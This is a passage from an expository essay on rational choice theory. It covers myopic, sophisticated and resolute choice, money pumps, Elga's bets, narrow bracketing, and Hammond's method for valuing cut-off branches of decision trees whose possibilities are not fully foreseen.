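When two students' ranges overlap in a subject, the teacher treats them as tied in that subject. Ann ranks above Bob because she is clearly better at maths and they tie in English. Bob and Carol rank equal because each is clearly better at one subject. Ann and Carol tie in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require the teacher to put Ann above Carol, but Bradley thinks the teacher does not have to do so given the marks. Suzumura consistency requires only that the teacher not rank Carol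 equal to Ann or above her.

Petersen's result covers only forced losses. The teacher could still suffer an unforced loss like Kay's by moving a prize from Ann to Carol and then from Carol to Bob. The teacher does not rank Ann and Carol against each other and ranks Carol and Bob equally, but ranks Bob below Ann.

### Two bets that are good only together

When offers involve risk, a myopic agent can miss a sure gain even if it maximizes expected utility. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes two bets that show how. If the bets are on a coin toss, Bet A loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and Bet B wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5.

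Suppose an agent has $20, thinks the coin is fair, and has logarithmic utility, so that w dollars are worth ln w to it. Logarithmic utility is a common way to model an agent that values each extra dollar less as it gets richer.

| Bets accepted | Money after heads | Money after tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $20 | $20 | 2.996 |
| A only | $10 | $35 | 2.929 |
| B only | $35 | $10 | 2.929 |
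| Both | $25 | $25 | 3.219 |

Suppose someone offers Bet A and the agent has no idea that Bet B will follow. It compares 2.929 with 2.996 and refuses. When Bet B arrives, the agent still has its $20, makes the same comparison and refuses again. It suffers no sure loss, but it finishes with $20 when accepting both bets would have given it $25 for certain.

Neither choice seems to be a mistake. Bet A was bad on its own, and by the time Bet B appeared, the agent could no longer get the $25. If the agent had accepted Bet A for some other reason, it would have accepted Bet B too, because that would have raised its expected utility from 2.929 to 3.219.

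Accepting Bet A can be the better choice even if the agent is unsure that Bet B will follow. If Bet B follows with probability q, accepting Bet A is worth 3.219q + 2.929(1 − q), which exceeds 2.996 when q is above about 0.23. A myopic agent refuses Bet A whatever q is, so myopia is a fault here once the agent has good reason to think a matching offer is likely.

The size of the stakes also matters, because with more than $30 the same agent would accept each bet on its own merits and collect the $5 without foresight. At $30, a single bet leaves the agent with either $20 or $45, and the average of their logarithms equals the logarithm of $30 because 20 × 45 = 30².

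### Elga's argument against imprecise probabilities

Elga devised the bets to argue that a perfectly rational agent's probabilities must be precise. Some philosophers think that an agent with thin evidence should have a range of probabilities instead. In Elga's example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag. No single number seems right for the chance that the next object will be toothpaste, so one might assign a range of 10% to 80%.

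Suppose the bets now depend on an uncertain proposition H instead of heads. Elga assumes that the agent values every dollar equally, knows in advance that both bets are coming, and will not change its opinion of H between them. If its probability for H is p, the expected gain is 15 − 25p dollars from Bet A and 25p − 10 dollars from Bet B. Bet A is worth taking when p is below 0.6, and Bet B when p is above 0.4. Every precise probability meets at least one of these conditions, so even a myopic agent that values money this way accepts at least one bet.

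With a probability range of 10% to 80%, the expected gain from Bet A falls from $12.50 to −$5 across the range, while the gain from Bet B rises from −$7.50 to $10. The agent has a preferential gap between accepting and refusing each bet, and adding a dollar to either option would not make the agent prefer it. Many of the rules proposed by philosophers and economists for such agents permit refusing both bets. Elga finds it absurd that a rational agent who knew both bets were coming could refuse them both.

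A defender of ranges might tell the agent to bet according to the midpoint, 45%. The agent would then value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, and Elga objects that the range was meant to avoid this precision. A defender might instead suggest that refusing Bet A narrows the range to 60%–80%, after which Bet B looks attractive. By the same reasoning, someone who puts on a rain poncho would have to become more confident of rain, although a choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

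The agent might instead refuse Bet A while planning to accept Bet B. Elga answers with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Accepting Bet B has the same consequences for her whether she refused Bet A or was never offered it, so Elga thinks rationality cannot require her to accept Bet B in one case and leave her free to refuse it in the other. This step relies on separability, and Elga acknowledges that defenders of resolute choice would disagree.

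Isaac Levi, who defends imprecise probabilities, accepts that an agent may rationally refuse both bets. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler disputes the principle of sequential choice that Elga relies on.

None of this counts against an agent that did not foresee Bet B, because Elga's premise applies only to agents who know about both bets in advance. Nor can someone who sees only the two refusals infer imprecise probabilities from them, since the logarithmic agent refused both bets with a probability for heads of exactly one half.

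### Narrow bracketing

People often miss such gains even when they can see both choices. Economists use the term narrow bracketing for evaluating several choices separately even though their results add up. *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2009) establishes which attitudes to risk make this habit safe and tests how often it leads people into mistakes.

Their theorem uses the risk premium, which is the expected payoff of a gamble minus the sure payment the agent considers equally good. An agent has constant absolute risk aversion if adding the same sum to every payoff of a gamble never changes its risk premium. Expected-utility maximizers with this property either have a utility function such as −e^(−rx), where x is money and r is a fixed positive number, or value every dollar equally.

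The theorem states that a narrow bracketer without constant absolute risk aversion will choose a dominated combination in some pair of independent two-way choices. A combination is dominated if anyone who prefers more money to less would prefer another available combination, whatever their attitude to risk. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion never chooses a dominated combination when the risks are independent.

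The logarithmic agent with $20 can illustrate the proof. Suppose it faces two choices that depend on separate fair coins:

- **First choice:** lose $2.50 for certain, or toss a coin to win or lose $10. The agent considers the toss as bad as a sure loss of $2.68, so it takes the sure loss.
- **Second choice:** receive $79.40 for certain, or toss a coin for either $70 or $90. The agent considers the toss as good as a sure $79.50, so it takes the toss.

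Together these choices give an even chance of gaining $67.50 or $87.50. The opposite choices would have given an even chance of gaining $69.40 or $89.40. The agent gave up $1.90 because it paid heavily to avoid a risk when it felt poor and then accepted a risk of the same size when it felt rich. It would do the same if the second choice came as a surprise after it had paid the $2.50.

Rabin and Weizsäcker also consider an agent that partly accounts for the combined result by using a weighted average of the broad view and the narrow one. Unless the agent's utility function has constant absolute risk aversion, some pair of choices leads it to a dominated combination, however small the weight on the narrow view.

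If the gambles may depend on the same event, as Elga's bets do, only agents that value every dollar equally are safe. An agent with utility −e^(−0.05x), where x is in dollars, has constant risk aversion but refuses each bet however rich it is, and so misses the $5.

The experiment repeated a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had published in 1981. Rabin and Weizsäcker recruited 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. In the main version, each participant received two decisions on one sheet and was told to examine both before choosing. One was between a sure gain of £2.40 and a 25% chance of gaining £10. The other was between a sure loss of £7.50 and a 75% chance of losing £10.

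Many people prefer the sure gain in the first decision and the gamble in the second. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of gaining £2.50 and a 75% chance of losing £7.50, which is ten pence better in either case. Other participants saw the four possible combinations already added up. A separate survey of American households used a larger version, with hypothetical gains and losses of up to $1,000.

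| Version | Participants | Chose the dominated pair |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, small real stakes, two decisions | 53 | 28% |
| Laboratory, small hypothetical stakes, two decisions | 44 | 34% |
| Laboratory, large hypothetical stakes, two decisions | 48 | 54% |
| Laboratory, small real stakes, combinations shown | 45 | 0% |
| Survey, large hypothetical stakes, two decisions | 88 | 66% |
| Survey, large hypothetical stakes, combinations shown | 86 | 6% |

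The participants had the information they needed, so a lack of foresight cannot explain their choices. The drop from 28% to zero suggests that most of them would have avoided the mistake if they had added up the results. In another problem in the survey, however, 29% chose a dominated pair even when they saw the combinations, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for this.

The share of people who chose a dominated pair probably understates how many bracket narrowly, since a narrow bracketer's tastes may happen to lead to a better pair. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate that people made about 89% of the decisions narrowly, but this estimate depends on the strong assumption that everyone has the same utility function. The theorem shows only that harmful pairs of choices exist, and they do not estimate how often such pairs arise outside the laboratory.

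### When myopia leads to a sure loss

So far, myopia has only made agents with complete, transitive preferences miss gains. It leads to sure losses when preferences are cyclic, as in the standard money pump. Cycles can come from a rule that looks reasonable. Bossert and Suzumura discuss an example in which Mr. Jones compares three properties by cost, space and location, and between any two prefers the one that is better on more counts. If the properties rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on cost, B, C, A on space and C, A, B on location, he prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

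Preferential gaps permit a sure loss, as with the teacher's prize, but do not force one. Preferences that violate independence can force a sure loss when a chance event falls between two offers, even if those preferences are complete and transitive. For example, the person described earlier prefers a certain $1 million to a coin toss for $3 million, but prefers to plan on the toss when a draw with a one-in-three chance of nothing comes first. This person starts with a ticket that has a two-in-three chance of winning $1 million.

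Before the draw, a trader offers to replace the ticket's $1 million prize with a fair coin toss for $3 million, for a fee of $1. The person prefers the new ticket, which has a one-in-three chance of $3 million, so they pay. If the ticket loses, they are $1 worse off than if they had refused. If it wins, the trader offers to change the prize back for another dollar. The person now prefers a certain million to the coin toss, so they pay again and end up $2 worse off. They lose money whether or not the ticket wins, even though each payment follows from a strict preference, assuming that a dollar is too little to reverse it.

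*Money pumping* calls this a weak money pump, because it leaves the agent poorer than if it had never traded but does not return the agent to its original position. The trader needs a new ticket to repeat the scheme. The post proves that agents with complete, transitive and continuous preferences are immune to such pumps if and only if they satisfy independence.

In the pump that *Money-Pump Arguments* uses against the same preferences, the agent can pay a fee to bind itself to the coin toss. Only an agent that reasons backward has a reason to pay. A myopic agent refuses and later switches to the certain million if it gets the chance. This leaves it with a gamble that it ranked lower at the start, but not with a sure loss.

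The fixed-ranking argument does not apply directly to the lottery ticket because the draw changes what the agent holds without any trade. Expected utility lets one extend the argument. Let U be the expected utility of whatever the agent holds, given the draws so far. An accepted trade never lowers U. A draw may raise or lower it, but the average of U after the draw, weighted by probability, equals U before it. So after any finite series of trades and draws,

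average final utility ≥ U at the start.

If the agent were certain to end with less than it would have had by refusing every offer, its average final utility would be lower than U at the start. A myopic agent that maximizes expected utility is therefore safe from sure loss even when draws occur between unforeseen offers, as long as it takes into account any information the offers carry about the draws.

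Suppose a trader has seen how a fair coin landed. If it landed heads, the trader offers a ticket that pays $10 on tails. If it landed tails, the trader offers a ticket that pays $10 on heads. Either ticket costs $4. A myopic agent that values every dollar equally and still thinks each side equally likely expects to receive $5, so it buys whichever ticket it is offered. It loses $4 either way because it did not consider why the trader chose that ticket.

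## Sophisticated choice with part of the tree missing

A sophisticated agent needs much more information than a myopic one. It has to know which choice points may follow each move, how likely each chance event is and where each branch ends. It also has to predict its own later choices.

In *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, Siniscalchi (2011) describes sophistication as holding correct beliefs about one's own future choices, and gives an example of how a wrong belief can leave an agent worse off. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are amber, and the other 60 are blue or green in an unknown mixture. Someone will draw one ball. With the prizes converted to dollars, a safe bet pays $50 if the ball is amber or blue and $100 if it is green. A flexible bet also pays $100 if the ball is green. If it is not green, the agent learns this, then picks amber or blue and wins $100 if the pick is correct.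 The agent values each bet at its expected payoff under the worst possible mixture.

At the start, the flexible bet followed by blue is worth $66.67, since 60 of the 90 balls are blue or green whatever the mixture. The safe bet is worth $50. The flexible bet followed by amber is worth only $33.33, because there may be no green balls. But once the agent learns that the ball is not green, it prefers amber, because amber then has at least a one-in-three chance, while the urn may contain no blue balls.

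An agent that predicts it will switch to amber takes the safe bet. An agent that knows the whole tree but wrongly expects to choose blue takes the flexible bet, switches to amber, and so carries out the plan it valued least.

### Paying with full foresight

Accurate predictions don't help every agent. The coffee drinker prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's Upfront Money Pump, the drinker holds A, and the trader offers A−, then B, then C, stopping as soon as the drinker accepts. The drinker foresees that if it refuses A−, it will take B, which it ranks below A−. It therefore accepts A− at once, paying for the cup it already had.

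This conclusion does not require assuming that the drinker would stay sensible after a foolish choice. Suppose that refusing A− were rational. The drinker would then still trust its own judgement when the trader offered B. If refusing B were also rational, the drinker would expect to take C at the last offer. But it prefers B to C, so refusing B would not be rational, and a rational drinker would take B. Refusing A− would therefore lead to B, which the drinker ranks below A−, so refusing A− would not be rational either.

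The drinker might reply that paying was the right decision, given what it would have done next. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts this and faults the drinker's preferences instead. The drinker would do better to refuse all three offers, but it can't count on itself to do so because its preferences are circular.

The drinker accepts the first offer because it expects the others, so the trader never has to make them. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz use this to raise the price. In their "ruinous" version, the first offer is to keep A for $1,000,000.02. Each refusal would bring the next cup in the cycle at a price one cent lower, through about 100 million possible offers, down to a final offer of C for a cent. If one-cent differences don't change the drinker's preferences at any price, it accepts the first offer and pays the million dollars.

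A trader with no other coffee to sell could collect the same payment from a drinker who wrongly expected the later offers. But because the trader would know something the drinker didn't, the loss would no longer show that the drinker's preferences were at fault.

The outcome depends on expectations, so suppose the drinker foresees only some of the later offers and learns of the others only when the trader makes them.

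| Later offers foreseen at the start | What the drinker does | Final cup |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | Accepts A− | A− |
| C only | Refuses A− because it expects C, then accepts B because it ranks B above C | B |
| B only | Refuses A− and B, then accepts C | C |
| Neither | Refuses A− and B, then accepts C | C |

The drinker that foresees only C does worst relative to A, the cup it started with. It ends with B, which it ranks below A and even below A−. With no foresight it would have ended with C, which it ranks above A, although its preferences are circular and it also ranks B above C. Learning about one more future offer can therefore leave the drinker with a cup it ranks below its original when it would otherwise have ended with one it ranks higher.

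### When the second offer is uncertain

The agent with $20 and logarithmic utility has no such trouble with its preferences. It should accept Bet A if the probability q that Bet B will follow is above about 0.23, since the two bets together guarantee a $5 gain. A sophisticated agent can use this threshold because it predicts that it would accept Bet B if it already held Bet A.

The threshold depends on how much harm losing a single bet would do. An agent with only $15 should wait for a probability of about 0.41, because losing $10 would leave it with $5.

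A rough estimate of q is often good enough. An agent that puts q between 40% and 70% can accept without choosing an exact number. The two possible mistakes also differ in cost. If the agent accepts and Bet B never comes, it faces a coin toss that leaves it with $10 or $35, which it considers as bad as a certain loss of $1.29. If it refuses and Bet B does come, it misses a sure $5. Neither mistake guarantees a loss, because Bet A might still win on its own.

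The agent can also work out what advance notice is worth. If q is one half, it should pay up to about 73 cents to learn, before it decides on Bet A, whether Bet B is coming.

All of this requires a description of Bet B. If the agent knows only that people who accept Bet A tend to hear from the bookmaker again, it can't predict its later choice or calculate a threshold.

### The Sirens in four trees

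In the growing trees that Hammond draws for the voyage of Ulysses, each addition changes the advice that backward induction gives.

| Tree | What the sailor knows about | Advice from backward induction | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A short route near the island and a long route around it | Pass near | Arrive early |
| 2 | The song, after which sailors can go on or stay and die | Go around | Arrive late |
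| 3 | Wax for everyone's ears | Pass near with wax | Arrive early |
| 4 | Ropes to hold Ulysses, who leaves his ears open | Pass near, wax the crew's ears and tie up Ulysses | Hear the song and survive |

In the second tree, a sophisticated sailor must also predict their own choice after hearing the song. They could in principle sail on, but no earlier sailor had the willpower, so they expect to stay.

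The first tree lacks both the danger and the remedy. A sailor who follows it steers towards the island, as he would with the fourth tree, but, unaware of the danger, he has no wax ready and dies there. The second tree includes the danger but not the remedy. A sailor who follows it reasons correctly and survives, but takes a detour that he could have avoided with wax.

When the chooser gets the information also matters. Circe tells Ulysses everything before he sets out, so he can still use it. The earlier sailors discovered the second tree when they came within earshot, and by then they could no longer leave.

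Hammond's method is for an agent that expects its decision tree to grow but can describe the growth only in part. An agent that can describe the growth completely has a larger tree and can reason backward through it as usual. Hammond thinks theory cannot help an agent that has no idea its tree might grow.

### Cutting the tree and valuing the cuts

Hammond published the method in a working paper of July 2025 and revised it in January 2026. It works as follows.

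1. The agent draws the tree as far as it can usefully describe it, and cuts each branch where the detail runs out.
2. It puts a number on each cut. The number estimates the expected utility it would have calculated there if it could have analysed the missing part in full.
3. It reasons back from the ends and the cuts to the present.
4. It makes only the first move. It then drops the branches it can no longer reach, uses the time this saves to add detail elsewhere, revises its numbers and starts again.

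Let v(n) be the value of a point n in the tree. The rules for step 3 are

- at a final outcome, v(n) = the utility of that outcome;
- at a cut, v(n) = g(n), the agent's subjective value;
- at a chance point, v(n) = Σ p(m) · v(m), summed over the points m that come next;
- at a choice point, v(n) = the highest v(m) among the points m that come next.

Only the rule for cuts is new. The 2025 version also gives a rule for a branch that may or may not grow. The agent inserts a chance point on the branch, with a probability η that something new happens there:

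v = (1 − η) · v(old continuation) + η · v(new continuation).

Hammond requires η, the probability that the tree grows, to lie strictly between zero and one. If growth is impossible, the extra point is useless, and if growth is certain, the new continuation should replace the old one. An agent that can't describe the new continuation immediately truncates it and assigns it a numerical value.

A sailor has only the first tree but has heard that some ships don't come back. He gives an early arrival a utility of 10 and a late one 8. He thinks there is a 30% chance that something he can't describe will happen near the island, and he gives that event a utility of g. Passing near the island has an expected utility of 0.7 · 10 + 0.3g, which exceeds the 8 from going around only if g is above about 3.3. If he fears the worst and sets g at zero, he goes around.

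The number therefore protects him as well as the second tree does, although he has never heard of the Sirens. It can't give him the wax, so for that he has to ask someone who knows the island. If he finds values of g both above and below 3.3 believable, his calculation gives him a reason to ask before sailing. Hammond compares this to a chess player deciding which lines of play deserve more thought before moving.

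An agent can easily put a cut on one branch and forget the other. For the agent with $20, Bet A alone is worth 2.929 and refusing it is worth 2.996. Suppose the agent expects an unlisted offer that will add 0.1 to its utility whether or not it accepts Bet A. If it counts the offer only on the branch where it accepts, Bet A seems to be worth 3.029 against 2.996 for refusing, so it accepts. If it counts the offer on both branches, refusing is worth 3.096 against 3.029 for accepting, so it should refuse.

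### What the theorem establishes

Hammond's earlier work gave a justification for maximizing expected utility in ordinary decision trees. It requires that the outcomes of an agent's behaviour depend only on which outcomes were available, not on how the tree arranges the choices, and that the same hold for any part of the tree that begins at a later point. Together with a continuity condition, these requirements imply that the agent acts as if it had a utility for each outcome and a probability for each event, and maximized expected utility.

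The main theorem extends this result to finite trees that have grown and that the agent has cut. The agent must still maximize expected utility, using subjective values in place of outcomes at the cuts. The extension is a short step because a cut is just another end of the shortened tree, and the original result places no special restriction on what the ends contain.

The utilities of old and new outcomes must be on the same scale, so Hammond fixes the utilities of two reference outcomes and measures each new outcome against gambles between them. For example, a sailor might assign utility 0 to dying and 10 to arriving early, then discover that he could also arrive with a torn sail. If he finds that exactly as good as a 70% chance of arriving early and a 30% chance of dying, its utility is 7.

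The theorem allows any values at the cuts, just as it allows any utilities and any positive probabilities. A sailor who likes surprises and sets g at 9 satisfies it, and so does one who sets g at zero. Hammond acknowledges this and says that full rationality would require some justification for all three sets of numbers.

The theorem also assumes complete preferences and separability, which some agents will not satisfy. Assigning one number to each cut requires complete preferences, so Kay, whose preferences have a gap between the beach and the painting course, can't use the method as it stands. Hammond assumes separability by specifying what the agent does at each point without reference to its earlier plans. The theorem also covers only finite trees, which excludes problems that have no last choice.

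### Flexibility as a source of value

An agent that doesn't know what will follow a cut may still know how much freedom it will have there. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies people who choose a set of options now and pick one option from it later. They have a preference for flexibility if they consider every set at least as good as any smaller set within it. They may then strictly prefer two sets combined to either one alone.

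Someone who knows their future tastes has no use for this, since a set is worth only as much as its best member. Kreps shows that a preference for flexibility can come from uncertainty about those tastes. In the simplest version of the theorem, with finitely many options, the value of a set S is

U(S) = Σᵢ max u_i(x), taken over the options x in S,

where each u_i describes one taste the person might turn out to have, and the probability of that taste is already part of u_i. Complete and transitive preferences over sets fit this formula exactly when they meet two conditions. A larger set is never worse. And if adding certain options to a set does not improve it, adding them still does not help once the set contains other options as well.

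Suppose a traveller is equally likely to be tired or restless next month. If tired, the traveller will value the beach at 10 and a painting course at 4. If restless, the values will be 3 and 9. A ticket for either one alone is worth 6.5. A ticket that leaves the choice open is worth ½ · 10 + ½ · 9 = 9.5, and the traveller can assign this value to the point where the tree is cut off without drawing the branches beyond it.

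This traveller still has a list of the holidays and possible tastes, but unforeseen offers are on nobody's list. Hammond takes from Kreps only the general idea that the agent should estimate what a position will prove to be worth. Hammond also mentions Arrow and Fisher (1974) on investments that damage the environment. A developer who builds too little can build more later, but one who builds too much may be unable to undo it, so Arrow and Fisher want the lost options counted against building. The same reasoning favours keeping money or free time in reserve when one expects offers one can't describe.

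More freedom is not always better. Ulysses would rather have sailing on as his only option near the island than have a choice between sailing on and staying. The coffee drinker pays for A− to escape later offers. Both violate Kreps's first condition because they expect to use their freedom in a way they now disapprove of. So an agent can value a cut by counting the options beyond it only if it expects to choose among them in a way it now approves of.

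Kreps's formula describes only the choice among sets. Ahn and Sarver connect it with the later choice from the chosen set, and establish when the tastes a person allowed for match the ones they later show. They also describe how a person behaves when they have completely overlooked some tastes. For instance, a traveller might pay nothing to add a ski trip to a set of holidays, then choose the ski trip whenever it is available. An observer could conclude that the traveller undervalued the larger set. Kraus and Sagi allow for agents that can't completely rank their future decisions. When agents can rank them completely, the theory reduces to ordinary period-by-period backward reasoning.

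### Planning to become more aware

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that principles of rational choice give no guidance on some of life's largest decisions. In Paul's view, nobody can know what it is like to be a parent before becoming one, so a childless person has no proper basis for valuing the outcome. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, agree that the ignorance is deep but deny that it makes rational choice impossible. They treat it as anticipated awareness growth, in which the would-be parent can't list all the relevant outcomes but expects to be able to list more later. For example, parents may discover a kind of tiredness that still lets them function, or find that their child's sociability affects how much they enjoy their time together.

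Steele and Stefánsson add a catch-all outcome for everything the person can't list, and propose a principle for valuing it. Let v be the person's present values and v⁺ the values they may have after becoming more aware. For any outcome o,

v(o | v⁺) = v⁺(o).

So, supposing they will later value o in a certain way, they should value it that way now. This principle applies only if they will have become more aware and no other change will have made them a worse judge.

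If the person does not know which values they will have, they take an average:

v(o) = Σ P(vᵢ⁺) · vᵢ⁺(o).

Suppose a would-be parent thinks there is a 50% chance they will later value the unlisted part of parenthood at 12, a 30% chance they will value it at 6, and a 20% chance they will value it at −5. They should now value it at 6 + 1.8 − 1 = 6.8.

This simple average assumes that the person is sure their awareness will grow, does not care which values they end up with, and expects the probabilities of events to stay the same. If the probabilities may change too, the person must average the products of value and probability. Suppose there is an even chance of learning that the catch-all has probability 0.1 and value 10, or that it has probability 0.5 and value −10. Its average contribution is ½ · 1 + ½ · (−5) = −2, so the person can't ignore it even though its average value is zero. The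 contribution is negative because the bad version is more probable.

A critic may doubt that anyone has probabilities for the opinions they will hold after learning things they can't yet imagine. Steele and Stefánsson answer that people can learn from others who have had the experience and from similar decisions in their own past. Grant and Quiggin suggest that people intervening in the environment should expect surprises to be bad. Steele and Stefánsson build on this proposal but prefer to draw such lessons from narrower groups of cases. Someone changing careers, for example, might find that surprises tend to be moderately good or moderately bad. They would rely on a general attitude to the unknown, of the sort Karni and Vierø use, only as a last resort. They admit that their principle may rarely apply, because it requires a person to have particular later values in mind and a reason to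 trust them.

One argument for a more general form of the principle is that violating it can lead to a sure loss, as in a variation on the Upfront Money Pump. A man owns a motorbike and prefers it to a van. He is certain that after his child is born he will prefer the van, only because he will know more about what parents need. A trader will offer him the van for the motorbike after the birth, but offers today to cancel that exchange for a dollar. The man predicts that he would accept the exchange. He would now rather lose a dollar and keep the motorbike than end up with the van, so he pays. He has spent a dollar to keep what he could have kept by refusing both offers. If he had adopted his better-informed preference today, he would have had no reason to pay.

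### Can a wrong value bring a sure loss?

An agent may have no idea that a value is wrong. This is more common than the case of the man with the motorbike, who disagrees with a self he already trusts. Suppose a travel club charges $5 to join and promises its members unusual offers that nobody can describe in advance. A traveller who thinks the offers are worth $8 joins, and no offers come. Whatever else happens, the traveller is $5 poorer than if they had refused. A myopic agent would have kept the money, because membership without any offers is worth nothing. A sophisticated agent gives up the myopic agent's guarantee against loss by putting a value on what may come later.

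This was a sure loss in the tree the traveller actually faced, but not in every tree the traveller considered possible. Some of those contained good offers, so the traveller could not have known beforehand that joining would turn out badly.

There is a limit to how much an agent can lose in this way. Let k be what it keeps by refusing every offer, and suppose it trusts itself to go on refusing if that is best. It then values its best first move at some number V that is at least u(k). If it finishes with utility f, then

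u(k) − f ≤ V − f.

The right-hand side is how far the agent's estimate of its own prospects falls between the first choice and the end. So the agent's loss is never greater than the fall in its estimate. The traveller expected to come out $3 ahead and finished $5 behind, so the estimate fell by $8 and the loss was $5.

Suppose the agent always sets its present value at the average of the values it may hold later, as Steele and Stefánsson recommend. Then it can't be certain that its estimate will fall, because an average can't be higher than every number that goes into it. It also can't be certain of a loss. By the same reasoning, a myopic agent that maximizes expected utility can't be certain of a loss when draws occur between offers.

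An agent without this discipline can suffer a loss it could have predicted from the start. A traveller might value the club's offers at $8 every spring, despite knowing that by autumn they will think the offers worthless. If they join for $5 each spring and never use the membership, they will have lost $25 after five years.

Values that are too low can also cause a sure loss. Suppose a traveller expects the club's offers to be bad and pays $2 to come off its mailing list. If ignoring the letters costs nothing and the traveller trusts their own judgement, the letters can't do any harm, so the $2 is wasted. Such an agent should never value a cut below what it could keep by refusing everything from there on. Ulysses can't apply this rule near the island, because he doesn't trust himself to refuse.

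More often, a low value makes the agent miss a gain. The sailor who sets g at zero takes a detour and gets home late, and he may never learn that wax would have let him avoid it.

### Where the values come from

Sometimes an agent knows the form of its later problem but not the details. Hammond works through the case of a consumer who must invest now, before knowing which goods will exist next year. Suppose that once the facts are known, there will be an ideal sum t to have invested, and that investing b instead will cost the consumer ½s(b − t)² in utility. The number s measures how much a mistake matters. Neither s nor t is known yet. The best investment is

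b = E[s · t] / E[s],

where E is the average over everything the consumer thinks possible. If the ideal sum is equally likely to be $10,000 with s = 1 or $40,000 with s = 3, the consumer should invest (10,000 + 120,000) / 4 = $32,500. The plain average of $25,000 would give too little weight to the case where mistakes are expensive.

The consumer doesn't have to name the new goods, but they must believe that the loss from a mistake will keep this form however the world changes, and they still need probabilities for s and t.

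Chess provides much more evidence about valuing cuts, because both people and programs constantly have to do it. Published tables give perfect play for positions with no more than seven pieces. In almost every other position, a player looks some way ahead, stops, and judges the position at the end of each line. Monte Carlo tree search evaluates a position by playing many simulated games from it with partly random moves and averaging the results. Hammond notes that programs using this search could not at first beat the best human players at Go. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go at a superhuman level, combines the search with a neural network that learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself.

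This is strong evidence that an agent can cut a tree, estimate the values at the cuts well and reason back successfully. But a chess program cuts its tree because time is limited. The rules determine every legal move, so the program can always generate a continuation it left out. Every game also ends in a win, a loss or a draw, which lets the program correct its estimates over millions of games. A simulation can't produce an offer that nobody has put into it. If a sailor who died on his chosen route had first simulated 10,000 voyages with the first tree, he would have arrived early in all of them and become very confident in that route.

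Hammond nevertheless treats chess as an example of a growing tree, because a player's understanding of a game grows during play. In 2006 the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost to the program Deep Fritz by overlooking a checkmate in one move. He played the losing queen move on his 34th turn, and said afterwards that he had first calculated the line on his 29th and rechecked it after every move. Hammond thinks Kramnik had become attached to an old picture of the game and failed to revise it. The example illustrates why the agent should redraw its tree before each move, but it reveals little about unforeseen possibilities, since thousands of weaker players would have seen the checkmate if shown the board.

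Outside games, Hammond recommends scenario planning, which the oil company Shell used. Planners work out a few possible futures in detail, picking those that could change the decision even if others are more likely. Hammond says the technique has proved useful in some businesses, but offers no comparison with firms that did not use it.

A fairer test of cut trees would withhold some offers from the agents until the moment of choice. Each agent would have to fix its values beforehand, and the experimenter would compare its losses and missed gains with those of a myopic agent facing the same offers. The experimenter would also need to vary how closely the withheld offers resembled earlier surprises, because an agent that bases its values on past surprises has little evidence about new kinds of offer.

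## Resolute choice when the plan did not foresee everything

A sophisticated agent treats its later choices as fixed and plans around them. Edward McClennen, the philosopher who proposed resolute choice, thought an agent could often do better by settling those choices at the start and keeping to them.

In *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, Jean-Yves Jaffray gives an example of what a sophisticated agent can lose. It uses the urn described earlier, which holds 30 amber balls and 60 that are blue or green in an unknown mixture. The agent again values each bet at its expected payoff under the worst possible mixture. Someone will toss a fair coin and draw one ball.

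Before the toss, the agent may take a side bet that pays $1 for certain, plus $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is blue, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is green. If the agent declines, it sees how the coin lands and then chooses between two bets. A bet on amber pays $100 if the ball is amber. The other bet, on blue after heads or green after tails, pays $2 for certain, plus $100 if the ball is that colour.

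| Plan | Value before the toss |
|---|---|
| Take the side bet | $34.33 |
| Decline, then pick amber | $33.33 |
| Decline, then pick blue after heads or green after tails | $35.33 |

Before the toss, a plan to pick blue after heads and green after tails has a one in three chance of winning, however the 60 balls divide. But after heads the agent values blue at only $2, since the urn may contain no blue balls, and it values amber at $33.33. A sophisticated agent predicts that it will pick amber, so it takes the side bet. A resolute agent declines the side bet and follows the plan, which pays exactly $1 more than the side bet whatever the coin and the ball turn out to be.

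The same reasoning applies to any known tree with finitely many plans. Suppose an agent ranks plans completely and transitively, and always ranks a plan below another that turns out better whatever happens. The agent picks a plan that it ranks at least as high as every other, including the plan of refusing every offer. If the chosen plan were certain to turn out worse than another, the agent would have ranked it below that one. So the chosen plan can't lead to a sure loss or miss a sure gain. This argument doesn't use independence, so an agent that violates independence can keep its preferences and still avoid both.

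McClennen describes an agent's resolute choice as a "cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". Jaffray points out that sophisticated choice is the recommended strategy in game theory for selves that do not cooperate. But the successive selves of one person share many interests and can't hide their intentions from each other, which should make cooperation easier.

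Instead of simply obeying the first self, later selves might promise only that each move they make will belong to some undominated plan. Jaffray shows that this promise is enough to prevent money pumps, but the agent may still end up with a dominated plan, because each of its moves can come from a different undominated plan.

Resolute choice also takes more computation. Since the right move at one point depends on the rest of the tree, the agent can't rely on backward induction and may have to compare whole plans. With ten yes-or-no choices and a coin toss after each of the first nine, there are 2¹⁰²³ plans.

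### Acting against a present preference

The main objection to resolute choice is that it asks agents to act against what they now prefer. In the Upfront Money Pump, where the trader offers A−, then B, then C, a resolute coffee drinker plans to refuse all three offers and keeps A without paying. But when offered C, the drinker has to refuse it despite preferring it to A. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls this irrational because the descriptions of the cups already include everything the drinker cares about. If the drinker prefers C all things considered, no further reason can favour A.

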